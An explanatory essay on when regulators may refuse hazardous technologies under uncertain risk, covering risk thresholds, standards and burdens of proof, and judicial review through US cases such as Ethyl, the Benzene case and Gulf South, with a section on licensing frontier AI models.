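# When may a regulator refuse a hazardous technology on uncertain risk? Evidence standards from administrative and land-use law to frontier AI

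## What does a licensing body have to decide when the harm is uncertain?

A licensing body is a public authority whose approval an activity or product needs before it may go ahead. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and a town's zoning board approves many ordinary buildings. Most of the work is routine, but it becomes hard when the proposed activity or product could kill people and nobody knows how likely that is. The body still has to decide, and a delay has the same effect as a refusal while it lasts.

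Uncertain harm raises four separate questions for a licensing body: how large a risk must be to justify refusal, how sure the body must be that the risk is that large, who loses if the evidence does not settle the matter, and how closely a court will check the body's answer. People tend to argue such cases over whether harm must be probable or merely possible, which runs the four questions together. Two officials applying the same rule of "proof of harm" can reach opposite decisions on the same application, because the rule leaves all four questions open.

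### Approval before the fact

Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as a discretionary permission that a statute empowers an agency to give, that courts can review, and that lets the holder do what the statute otherwise forbids. A strict permit rule requires a firm to get permission before it builds, whereas without a permit rule it could build until somebody stopped it. Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum between exemption and prohibition. Near the exemption end are general permits, which cover a whole class of activity and let everyone who qualifies proceed unless the agency withdraws approval. Near the other end are specific permits, which an applicant must request and support with evidence about the particular project. They think general permits suit activities that individually carry small risks, and specific permits suit activities whose risks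 are high but can be reduced by careful conditions. A reactor or a large chemical store belongs in the second group.

Most of the law's other tools work later than prior approval does. A court can award damages to people hurt in an accident, and a legislature or regulator can ban a product that is already on sale. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to stop an activity or not to begin it, when somebody who expects to be harmed sues for one. In all these cases the activity is lawful at first and the objector has to act against it, so the people exposed to the hazard bear the burden of uncertainty. Prior approval shifts that burden to the applicant, who has to wait.

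Objectors can be in a weak position, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) illustrates. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California, which they said could cause permanent hearing loss and decompression sickness in marine mammals. The lower courts granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the full case, reasoning that a plaintiff with a strong case only has to show a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and required plaintiffs to show that such harm is likely. It added that even likely harm would not have been enough here, because the Navy's interest in realistic training outweighed it. Justice Ginsburg dissented, preferring a sliding scale on which a very strong legal case makes up for a lower likelihood of harm.

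A test of that kind would make no sense for licensing a dangerous plant, because officials could refuse a chemical store only if it was likely to kill its neighbours. A licensing statute can allow refusal at a far lower probability of harm, which is much of the reason for having one.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations for choosing between regulating a hazard in advance and letting people sue after harm: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party causing harm could pay for all of it, whether that party might never face a suit, and what each system costs to run. For severe hazards, ability to pay is often decisive and favours regulation. A company with $10 million in assets whose plant could do $500 million of damage can lose only a fiftieth of the harm it might cause. Knowledge usually favours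 liability, since a firm tends to understand its own process better than any official does. Requiring a specific permit partly solves this problem, because the firm must hand over information to get a decision. A government can also use both approaches. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, asked whether the two are substitutes or complements. They have long coexisted in land use, where zoning keeps factories off residential streets and nuisance law lets neighbours sue over smoke from a factory nearby.

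Requiring prior approval has drawbacks. Biber and Ruhl note that the expense of getting a permit burdens small firms most and protects companies that already hold one. Jason Scott Johnston recounts a more basic complaint by Richard Epstein, a legal scholar and long-standing critic of land-use regulation, that an "absolute power to issue or deny permits" has inverted the proper distribution of power. The complaint has force wherever an official can refuse a permit on a hunch, and rules about evidence are the main safeguard against such refusals.

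### The four questions

The **risk threshold** is how large a risk must be, in probability and severity together, before the law allows a regulator to refuse approval. It can be a number, such as one death per million people per year, or a phrase that officials and courts must interpret, such as the "significant risk" that US law requires for some workplace rules. Setting a threshold means deciding how much danger is acceptable for the sake of fertiliser, electricity or medicine, which data alone cannot settle.

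The **standard of proof** is how sure the decision-maker must be that the risk exceeds the threshold. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said its function is to inform factfinders of the "degree of confidence" society expects of them. The usual civil standard is preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard, and the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, is higher still. A legislature can also set a standard below preponderance, for example by letting an agency act on reasonable grounds for concern.

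The **burden of proof** determines who loses when the evidence does not settle the question. The US Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule to disability claims by coal miners and dock workers, under which the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must proceed. The Act places the burden on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise, which the Court read to mean that the proponent loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of proof therefore matters most for the least understood hazards, because ties should be rare for an old, well-studied hazard but may be the normal case for a new technology.

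The **standard of review** is how closely a court checks an agency's decision. It is easy to confuse with the standard of proof. The National Law Review points out that "preponderance of the evidence" is a standard of proof, while "substantial evidence" is a standard of review. Substantial evidence means enough relevant evidence that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, which can be less than a preponderance. An agency may therefore have to find that a danger is more likely than not, while the court later asks only whether a reasonable agency could have reached that finding. Under another common test, arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally.

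Even judges mix up the burden of proof (who must prove a claim) and the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be). In a Hawaii land-use case on FindLaw, about an alleged error in a conservation map, the court held that "the proper burden of proof is the preponderance of the evidence standard". The Washington Administrative Code's *Burden and standard of proof* (2024) separates the two for one state commission. The standard on all factual issues is preponderance of the evidence, the commission carries the burden for its final decision, and anyone who appeals that decision carries the burden from then on.

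### How likely, and how sure

Probability and confidence are easy to confuse because people express both as percentages. Decades of records for a familiar storage tank design might show about one serious failure in every 100,000 years of operation. An official can be confident that this risk is small. For a tank made of a new alloy, one disputed laboratory test might suggest that it could crack once in a hundred years. That risk is a thousand times larger, but the official has little confidence in the estimate.

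Suppose the law lets the official refuse a tank only if clear and convincing evidence shows that its yearly risk exceeds one in a million. The official can refuse the familiar tank because good records prove that it exceeds the limit, but may well be unable to refuse the new one because little can be proved about its risk. A demanding standard of proof, on its own, therefore favors technologies whose risks are poorly understood.

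What the official can say also depends on the kind of knowledge available, and the best kind is a known frequency. Suppose operators have run tanks of one design for a combined 30,000 years without a fatal release. If the true yearly risk per tank were 1 in 10,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of a record this clean, so the record is decent evidence that the risk is no higher. Three hundred clean years would be equally good evidence only that the risk is no higher than 1 in 100. A clean record is evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed the harm. In *Winter* the Navy relied on 40 years of sonar training without a documented injury to a marine mammal, and the plaintiffs answered that beaked whales dive so deep that their injuries could go undetected.

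Often the proposed technology has no such record, so experts build a contested estimate from the failure rates of its parts and assumptions about how the parts interact. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, no one can give a well-founded probability. Experts may still offer numbers, but they are then expressing opinions, and the question of whether the risk is "more likely than not" above 1 in 1,000 has no firm answer.

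### An ammonia store

Ammonia is a raw material for fertiliser and a toxic gas when it escapes. Suppose a company asks a county board for permission to build an ammonia store near some houses (the figures here are invented). Its engineer estimates a 1 in 100 chance each year that a valve will fail, a 1 in 10 chance that the automatic shut-off will then fail too, and a 1 in 10 chance that the wind will then carry a lethal cloud to the houses. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal release each year.

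An expert for the neighbours accepts the valve figure but notices that the valve and the shut-off share a power supply, so she thinks that when one fails, the other will nearly always fail too. She also estimates that the wind is unfavourable one time in five, which brings her overall figure to 1 in 500. The board finds the two experts equally persuasive.

Under the county's rules, the board may refuse only if it shows that the yearly risk more likely than not exceeds 1 in 1,000. It cannot show this, so it approves. The neighbours go to court, where the judge asks only whether a reasonable board could have made the same decision, and upholds the approval. In the table, one rule changes at a time and the evidence stays the same.

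| Question | Rule that led to approval | Changed rule | Why the store now loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Refuse above 1 in 1,000 a year | Refuse above 1 in 20,000 a year | Both experts put the risk above the new line |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | A reasonable possibility | An even chance of exceeding the line is a reasonable possibility |
| Burden of proof | The board must show that the risk is too high | The company must show that it is low enough | A tie now goes against the company |
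| Standard of review | The court asks whether a reasonable board could approve | The court weighs the evidence afresh | A judge who believes the neighbours' expert overturns the approval |

The burden of proof mattered only because the board found the two sides equally convincing. Had it leaned 70 to 30 towards the company's engineer, shifting the burden would have changed nothing, since the company could still have shown that its store was more likely than not safe enough. If the company also had to meet a clear-and-convincing standard, it would probably lose again. So the effect of a proposal to "put the burden on industry" is hard to judge until its sponsors also state the standard of proof.

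A deferential court leaves the choice with the board. If the board had believed the neighbours' expert and refused, the court would most likely have upheld the refusal too.

A sensible board might avoid the dispute by approving the store on condition that the shut-off has its own power supply. If that brings the failure rate back to one in ten, even the neighbours' expert would put the risk at 1 in 5,000, well below the original limit. The board can do this only because the experts can identify what they disagree about.

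One way to decide how sure the board should be of danger before refusing is to compare the losses from each mistake. Let *L* be the loss from approving a store that turns out to be dangerous, *B* the benefit lost by refusing one that turns out to be safe, and *p* the probability that the store is dangerous. Refusal has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is one half, which is the "more likely than not", or preponderance, standard. If wrongly approving is 99 times worse, the cut-off drops to 1%. A National Academies volume describes a similar argument by the economist Talbot Page, who concluded that where the potential harm is many times greater than the benefit, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be proof enough of danger. This is a good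 argument against treating preponderance as the natural standard for everything, but it requires a value for *p*, which the board lacks under deep uncertainty.

### Frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws often define them by the computing power used to train them. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), discussed licences for releasing such models widely and also for developing them, since a model can be stolen, leaked or used within the company before release. Salvador, in *Certified Safe* (2024), set out a sequence in which a regulator first approves a plan for safe training, then sets the requirements for release while training runs, and monitors the model once it is in use. The usual reason for acting so early is that waiting may be fatal. Mark and Scher, in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), observe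 that governments have tended to respond after a catastrophe, as when the United States created its aviation regulator after a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They doubt that society could recover in the same way from an AI system that exceeds human intelligence and escapes control. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, adds that no company can compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe. These arguments concern the severity and irreversibility of the harm, but leave open how probable it is and how sure a regulator would have to be to refuse a licence.

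Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft bill, described in that report, would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or very large damage, but only with a judge's approval. This resembles an injunction more than a licence, since a developer could release its model unless the government won in court. The executive branch may already have moved closer to prior approval. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) describes a federal framework as de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check even which models it covers.

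## How likely must harm be before a US federal agency may restrict a technology?

US federal law sets no general minimum likelihood of harm. Congress writes a threshold into each statute, usually as a short phrase such as "will endanger" or "unreasonable risk of injury", and leaves agencies and courts to decide how much danger the phrase requires. The courts did most of this interpretation between 1975 and 1983, in disputes over asbestos, lead, benzene, formaldehyde and nuclear waste. In all of these except nuclear waste, the government wanted to restrict something already in use and had to justify the restriction. Some licensing statutes instead require the applicant to prove safety.

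### Asbestos fibres in Lake Superior

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The federal government, three states and several environmental groups sued. By 1973 their main argument was that the waste contained fibres very similar to amosite asbestos, a mineral that causes cancer in workers who inhale it. After 139 days of trial, a federal judge ordered the discharges to stop at once, which meant closing a plant with about 3,000 workers. The company appealed, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, decided the case in 1975 as *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA*.

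In their opinion (on Justia), the judges review the medical evidence item by item, and much of it is weak. Every study linking asbestos to disease in humans concerned inhaled fibres, so nobody knew whether swallowing them did any harm. A study for the trial court examined tissue from dead residents of Duluth who had drunk lake water for at least 15 years, and found virtually no fibres from the plant. Experiments on rats gave conflicting results. The plaintiffs' best evidence was that asbestos workers have a modestly raised rate of stomach and bowel cancer, perhaps because they cough up fibres and swallow them. One of the plaintiffs' experts calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibres in 18 years as such a worker did in four, but he assumed twice the concentration that the trial court had found. The company's expert, using other assumptions, thought a resident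 would have to drink water containing several hundred million fibres per litre for 60 years to match a worker's exposure.

The evidence about the air was stronger. People who lived near asbestos mines, or with asbestos workers, had developed mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, at exposures below normal factory levels. Even so, Dr Brown, an expert appointed by the trial court, could not predict that anyone in Silver Bay would get cancer. He said that as a scientist he could draw no conclusion about the water, but that as a physician he thought the fibres should not be in it.

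The appeals court upheld an order against Reserve Mining even though it accepted that harm was not "more likely than not". The Federal Water Pollution Control Act allowed the government to act against pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the judges read "endangering" to cover potential harm. A "reasonable medical concern" based on a respectable but unproved theory was enough. The rule in *Winter* that harm must be likely concerned preliminary injunctions. Reserve Mining's opponents had been through a full trial and, more importantly, could rely on a statute with a lower threshold.

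The low probability of harm did affect the remedy. The court held that the trial judge had gone too far in closing the plant immediately, because the health effects were unpredictable and closure would cause predictable economic damage. Reserve had told the judges it was willing to spend $243 million to clean up its air and water discharges. They found the evidence strong enough to require the cleanup, but gave the company a reasonable time to complete it.

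The Eighth Circuit's later ruling on the same company and fibres shows how much had depended on the word "endangering". The trial court had also fined the company for breaching its state permit, which prohibited "material adverse effects" on the water, and had treated a reasonable medical concern as such an effect. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), the Eighth Circuit rejected that reasoning and upheld the fines only because the waste had discoloured the lake. A medical concern did not meet the permit's wording, which required an actual effect.

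### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to raise its octane rating. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years. Makers of lead additives challenged the order before the D.C. Circuit in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

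Nobody seriously disputed that lead is poisonous at high doses, that the body can absorb it from the air, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also take in lead from food, and some children from old paint, so EPA could not isolate the harm done by exhaust. In the court's example, if airborne lead alone put 30 micrograms into every 100 grams of a person's blood, it would pose no danger, but food might add another 30, and 60 is a definite threat to health. The manufacturers wanted EPA to prove that exhaust was dangerous by itself. The court noted that EPA could then regulate almost no source of lead, since hardly any meets that test.

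The manufacturers also argued that EPA needed proof of actual harm, or at least proof that harm was "probable". A panel of three judges had struck the rule down, with one dissent, and the majority reasoned that the only convincing proof of future harm is harm that has already happened. The full court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that to endanger people is to threaten them, so that a hurricane endangers a town even if it never arrives. He also rejected any fixed probability. Danger has two components, probability and severity, and the public may be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as from a greater risk of a lesser one. The probability needed is inversely proportional to the harm, so if one harm is 100 times as bad as another, a hundredth of the probability should be enough. (The judges did not actually calculate anything.)

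The panel's view would have meant waiting a very long time to regulate lead, although it has the advantage that past harm is much harder to invent than future harm. The feared effects might take a lifetime of exposure to appear, and emissions had been at their current level for 20 years at most. Scientists could not find an unexposed population for comparison because lead was everywhere, and they could not ethically give people large doses to get results sooner.

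Wright let EPA rely on trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". EPA had to address the facts its decision depended on well enough for a court to see that the decision was rational, and it had to give adequate reasons when it assessed risks at the edge of scientific knowledge. Wright also compared the statute's phrase "will endanger" with a neighbouring section about pollutants that have "an adverse effect" on health, which he read as requiring actual harm. He stressed that EPA had found a "significant" risk, which was firmer than the medical concern in *Reserve Mining*. Congress evidently approved of the result, because in 1977 it replaced "will endanger" with the more permissive "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

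### Benzene at work

The U.S. Supreme Court was less sympathetic to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety rules, in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978, OSHA cut its limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm.

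OSHA had good evidence of harm at much higher levels. Nobody disputed that exposures of 25 to 40 ppm could cause blood disorders, and a study of two Ohio factories had found at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases, though the researchers' report wrongly suggested that exposures there had generally been below 15 ppm. At 10 ppm and below, the Court called the evidence "sketchy at best". OSHA thought this did not matter because its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and then to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It had not asked for public comments on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

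The new limit was also expensive. OSHA estimated that it would require about $266 million in capital spending and lower the exposure of only 35,000 workers. In the part of the oil refining industry that makes benzene, first-year spending came to about $82,000 for each worker who benefited.

The dispute concerned two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. One defines a safety standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The other requires the Secretary of Labor, when dealing with toxic materials, to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material damage to health. OSHA relied on the second provision, but Justice John Paul Stevens relied on the first and concluded that OSHA had to find a significant risk at the existing limit before it could consider how far to lower it.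 Because OSHA had made no such finding, the 1 ppm limit was struck down.

Stevens put the burden on the agency to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at 10 ppm posed a significant risk, as the Fifth Circuit later quoted him in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, he wrote. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it. For risks between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million, the agency has to make the judgement itself. Stevens added that it did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions about carcinogens,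 and err on the side of too much protection, as long as a reputable body of scientific opinion supported them.

Only three of the nine Justices joined this passage, so it has less formal authority than its fame suggests. Justice Powell joined most of Stevens's opinion but not that part, though he agreed that OSHA had failed to carry its burden. Justice Rehnquist voted against OSHA on the separate ground that Congress had handed over too much of its own power. Four Justices dissented. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, Justice Marshall argued for them that the Act did not require a finding of significant risk at all. A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing". OSHA nonetheless adopted the test. In 1987 it reissued the 1 ppm limit, this time with a numerical estimate that the risk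 at 10 ppm was far above one in a thousand.

The U.S. Supreme Court had left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), it upheld limits on cotton dust and held that the Act required no such comparison. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it may reduce that risk as far as is feasible.

### What has to be more likely than not

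The Benzene test requires an agency to show that a significant risk more likely than not exists. The harm itself need not be probable, because a small chance of harm can be a significant risk. On Stevens's own example, an agency meets the test if it is 51% sure that a vapour kills one regular user in a thousand.

Suppose an agency treats one death per thousand workers as significant (all figures here are invented). On the evidence, there is a 60% chance that a solvent kills 1 worker in 500 and a 40% chance that it is harmless. A worker's overall chance of dying from it is 0.6 × 1/500, or about 1 in 830. The agency can restrict the solvent because the true risk is more likely than not to exceed 1 in 1,000.

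A second solvent has a 10% chance of killing 1 worker in 10 and a 90% chance of being harmless. A worker's overall chance of dying is 1 in 100, about eight times higher than with the first solvent. Yet the agency loses, because the solvent is probably harmless and the agency must show that a significant risk more likely than not exists. Wright's approach in *Ethyl*, which accepts a lower probability of harm when the harm is more severe, seems to allow action in both cases. The result of the Benzene test in effect depends on the middle of the range of estimates, however bad the worst estimates are. This is a weakness when the worst case is catastrophic, though other decision rules exist for risks that nobody can quantify.

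Allowing agencies to use cautious assumptions partly solves this problem. Suppose a chemical kills 5 workers in 100 at an exposure of 100 ppm, and nobody has data for lower levels. If harm falls in a straight line with dose, 10 ppm will kill 5 workers in 1,000. If the body can cope with anything below 25 ppm, it will kill none. The data can't settle which model is right, but an agency may adopt the straight line if reputable scientists support it, and on that assumption the risk is clearly significant. In practice, an agency can therefore use its choice of model to show that a significant risk is more likely than not, even when its measurements alone can't show this. OSHA lost in 1980 because it assumed that no level was safe without establishing how large the risk was at 10 ppm.

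The plaintiffs in *Reserve Mining* probably could not have met Stevens's test, since the Eighth Circuit found only that the fibres in the water posed some risk "to an undetermined degree". That does not make the earlier decision wrong, because Stevens was interpreting the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and a statute that lets the government act against whatever endangers health can reasonably require less proof.

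### A ban on foam insulation

An agency can lose in court even when it has quantified the risk, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) did in *Gulf South*. In 1982 the CPSC banned urea-formaldehyde foam, insulation that installers pumped into the walls of existing houses, because the foam gives off formaldehyde gas. The agency's statute required it to find that the product posed an "unreasonable risk of injury", and required courts to check that substantial evidence supported the finding.

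The Commission started from an industry study in which rats that breathed high concentrations of formaldehyde developed nasal cancer. To estimate the danger to people at low concentrations, it entered the rat data and measurements from 1,164 insulated homes into a computer model called Global 79. For somebody who lived in an insulated home for nine years, the model estimated an added cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million, a range with a 95% chance of containing the true figure. The top of that range, about 1 in 20,000, is well below Stevens's example of a significant risk.

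The Fifth Circuit struck down the ban. Occupants of many of the 1,164 homes had complained about the foam, so the sample could not represent the average home that the model was supposed to describe. The Commission's laboratory tests had used wall panels in conditions like those of a house without heating or air-conditioning. The judges accepted that the foam appreciably raised formaldehyde levels, but not that such data could support a precise estimate of cancer risk. They also would not base an exact figure on a single rat experiment in which only about 240 animals had received the highest dose. The industry cited eleven studies covering 10,000 workers exposed to formaldehyde, none of which had found a statistically significant excess of cancer. The Commission replied that those studies were small and had not accounted for how much formaldehyde the workers breathed or for how long.

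The Commission also argued that the foam irritated people's eyes, throats and lungs. It had investigated 350 homes, and the National Academy of Sciences had advised it that no concentration was free of irritant effects. The court rejected this finding too, because the Commission had not estimated how often people would suffer such effects at the levels found in insulated homes.

So the Commission had estimated the cancer risk more precisely than its data allowed and had not been precise enough about irritation. The criticism of the sampling is hard to answer, because the Commission could have measured randomly chosen homes. The criticism of the rat study is more troubling, because regulators often have only one good animal experiment when they first have to decide. A rule that one is never enough would delay action on most new chemicals.

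The CPSC asked for a rehearing, alleging significant factual and legal errors, but the ruling stood. Solicitor General Rex Lee decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court, though the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* reports that he assured the Commission he did not disagree with the merits of its ban. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans. The Commission was therefore right to suspect the gas, but the classification does not establish how dangerous the foam was at the concentrations found in houses.

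### How closely the courts look

Two months after *Gulf South*, the Supreme Court was far more deferential to an agency on uncertain science in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume, when they considered a new reactor's environmental effects, that long-lived waste would never escape from a permanent repository, although no such repository existed. The D.C. Circuit thought the assumption unreasonable, but the Supreme Court upheld it without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that judges should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. She also noted that the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and balanced it with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the analysis.

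The standard of review explains part of the difference from *Gulf South*. The nuclear case came under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the Administrative Procedure Act's general test for rules made without a trial-type hearing. The D.C. Circuit said in *Ethyl* that a court applying this test presumes the agency's action valid and may not substitute its own judgement, but must still study even highly technical evidence closely. The Consumer Product Safety Act instead required substantial evidence, and the Fifth Circuit held that Congress chose that standard so that courts would scrutinize the agency's actions more closely.

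Courts disagree about whether substantial evidence is a tougher test than arbitrary-and-capricious review. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Board of Governors* (1984), Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that an agency needs the same factual support under either test, because a finding without substantial evidence is arbitrary. If he was right, *Gulf South* and *Baltimore Gas* came out differently mainly because only the court in *Baltimore Gas* trusted the agency's science. The wording of the two statutes may matter more, since the CPSC had to make a finding about a particular risk before it could ban a product, while the nuclear regulator only had to consider environmental effects and disclose them.

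Even when evidence is thin, courts defer to an agency only if it explains its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had said it was uncertain whether automatic belts would increase belt use. The Court held that citing uncertainty was not enough, and that an agency must explain what the available evidence shows and how its choice follows from it. An agency that wants to restrict a technology because the danger is uncertain must do the same.

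How sure an agency must be before it acts is a separate question. The Supreme Court answered it for formal hearings, which resemble trials, in *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981). The Commission had barred a fund manager, Charles Steadman, from the investment business for fraud, and he argued that it needed clear and convincing evidence. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the facts are more likely true than not. The Act's phrase is "substantial evidence". The Court read it in that provision as the agency's standard of proof, although elsewhere in the Act the same words describe what a reviewing court looks for.

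Suppose a commission hears conflicting experts and ends up 55% persuaded that a machine poses a significant risk. Under *Steadman*, that is enough to find that it does. A judge who reads the same evidence and is only 40% persuaded must still uphold the decision if a reasonable commission could have reached it. But if the commission had been only 40% persuaded, it could not have made the finding, even if a court would have considered the evidence substantial. *Steadman* does not govern ordinary rulemaking, where the agency gathers written comments instead of holding a trial. The standard of proof there depends on the statute, as it did in the Benzene case.

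### After *Loper Bright* and *Seven County*

From 1984, courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine and accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive. Where Congress has given an agency discretion, for instance through words like "appropriate" or "reasonable", judges must respect that grant and ensure the agency stays within its limits.

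The end of *Chevron* deference matters for risk thresholds because most of them are vague phrases. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to EPA's view that "will endanger" meant a significant risk of harm. A court interpreting the same words in a new statute could not defer in that way today. It might well reach the same result, since the *Ethyl* opinion also relied on dictionaries, neighbouring sections and a bill that Congress had rejected, but the agency could no longer win merely by offering a reasonable reading. *Loper Bright* left in place older decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, as well as deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices.

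The Court returned to that second kind of review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and the D.C. Circuit had found that its environmental study paid too little attention to the extra drilling and refining that would follow. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Writing for the majority, Justice Kavanaugh told courts to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of such studies, and relied on *Baltimore Gas* for predictive and scientific judgements. The decision mainly changed how courts apply the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not set a limit on acceptable risk, and it left the thresholds in other statutes unchanged.

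*Baltimore Gas* and *Seven County* upheld decisions that helped projects go ahead, while the Benzene case and *Gulf South* struck down restrictions. The courts' reasons for deferring to agencies' scientific predictions are not limited to approvals, so an agency that refuses or restricts a technology should be able to claim deference too. But a court must first decide, without deferring to the agency, what level of risk the statute requires. If the court reads "endanger" to mean probable harm, even an excellent study showing a one-in-a-thousand risk will not justify a restriction.

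## What changes when the applicant must prove safety?

In the Benzene case, OSHA lost because it had not shown that the danger was probably significant. Under many licensing statutes, the applicant must instead show that its product is safe enough, and the agency can refuse without finding that the product does any harm.

Thalidomide is the best-known example. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear this sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge of the application, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. She suspected that the drug might damage nerves, but had no evidence that it harmed unborn children. If she had needed proof of danger, she would have had to let the drug through. Doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961. By then it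 had severely disabled thousands of children, very few of them American.

### New drugs

Congress tightened the law in 1962. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355*, the government must refuse a new drug if the company has not run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable", if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they "do not show" that it is safe, or if the government has "insufficient information" to tell. Only one of these grounds requires evidence of danger. But if none of the statute's grounds for refusal applies, the government must approve the drug, so an official cannot refuse it on suspicion alone.

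The company has to show that the drug is safe under the conditions prescribed, recommended or suggested in the proposed label, not that it is safe for everybody. The FDA judges safety by weighing a drug's risks against its benefits, so a cancer drug that makes patients very ill can count as safe if it also keeps them alive.

The company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which Congress defined here as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit explained that Congress had deliberately avoided the word "preponderance", and that a responsible body of qualified opinion is enough. A company can therefore succeed while some experts still disagree, provided it has proper studies. In a case that reached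 the U.S. Supreme Court, a company selling products that contained citrus bioflavonoid had submitted no such studies, and the FDA withdrew its approvals.

The company's burden continues after approval. The government must withdraw a drug if new evidence shows that it is unsafe or means that it is no longer "shown to be safe". When a company challenges a refusal or withdrawal in court, the U.S. Code makes the government's factual findings conclusive if substantial evidence (in the ordinary sense) supports them. The company therefore has to persuade the judges that no reasonable official could have found its information insufficient.

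### New chemicals

The maker of a new industrial chemical has an easier task. Until 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act let a company begin production if EPA had not acted within the review period, normally 90 days. Congress then amended the Act to make companies wait for EPA's decision. EPA's finding determines what the company may do under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2604*.

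| What EPA finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | EPA must restrict or ban it, as far as protection requires |
| EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or people or the environment will meet it in substantial quantities | EPA must issue an order that limits or prohibits it, and the company may produce only within the order |
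| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start |

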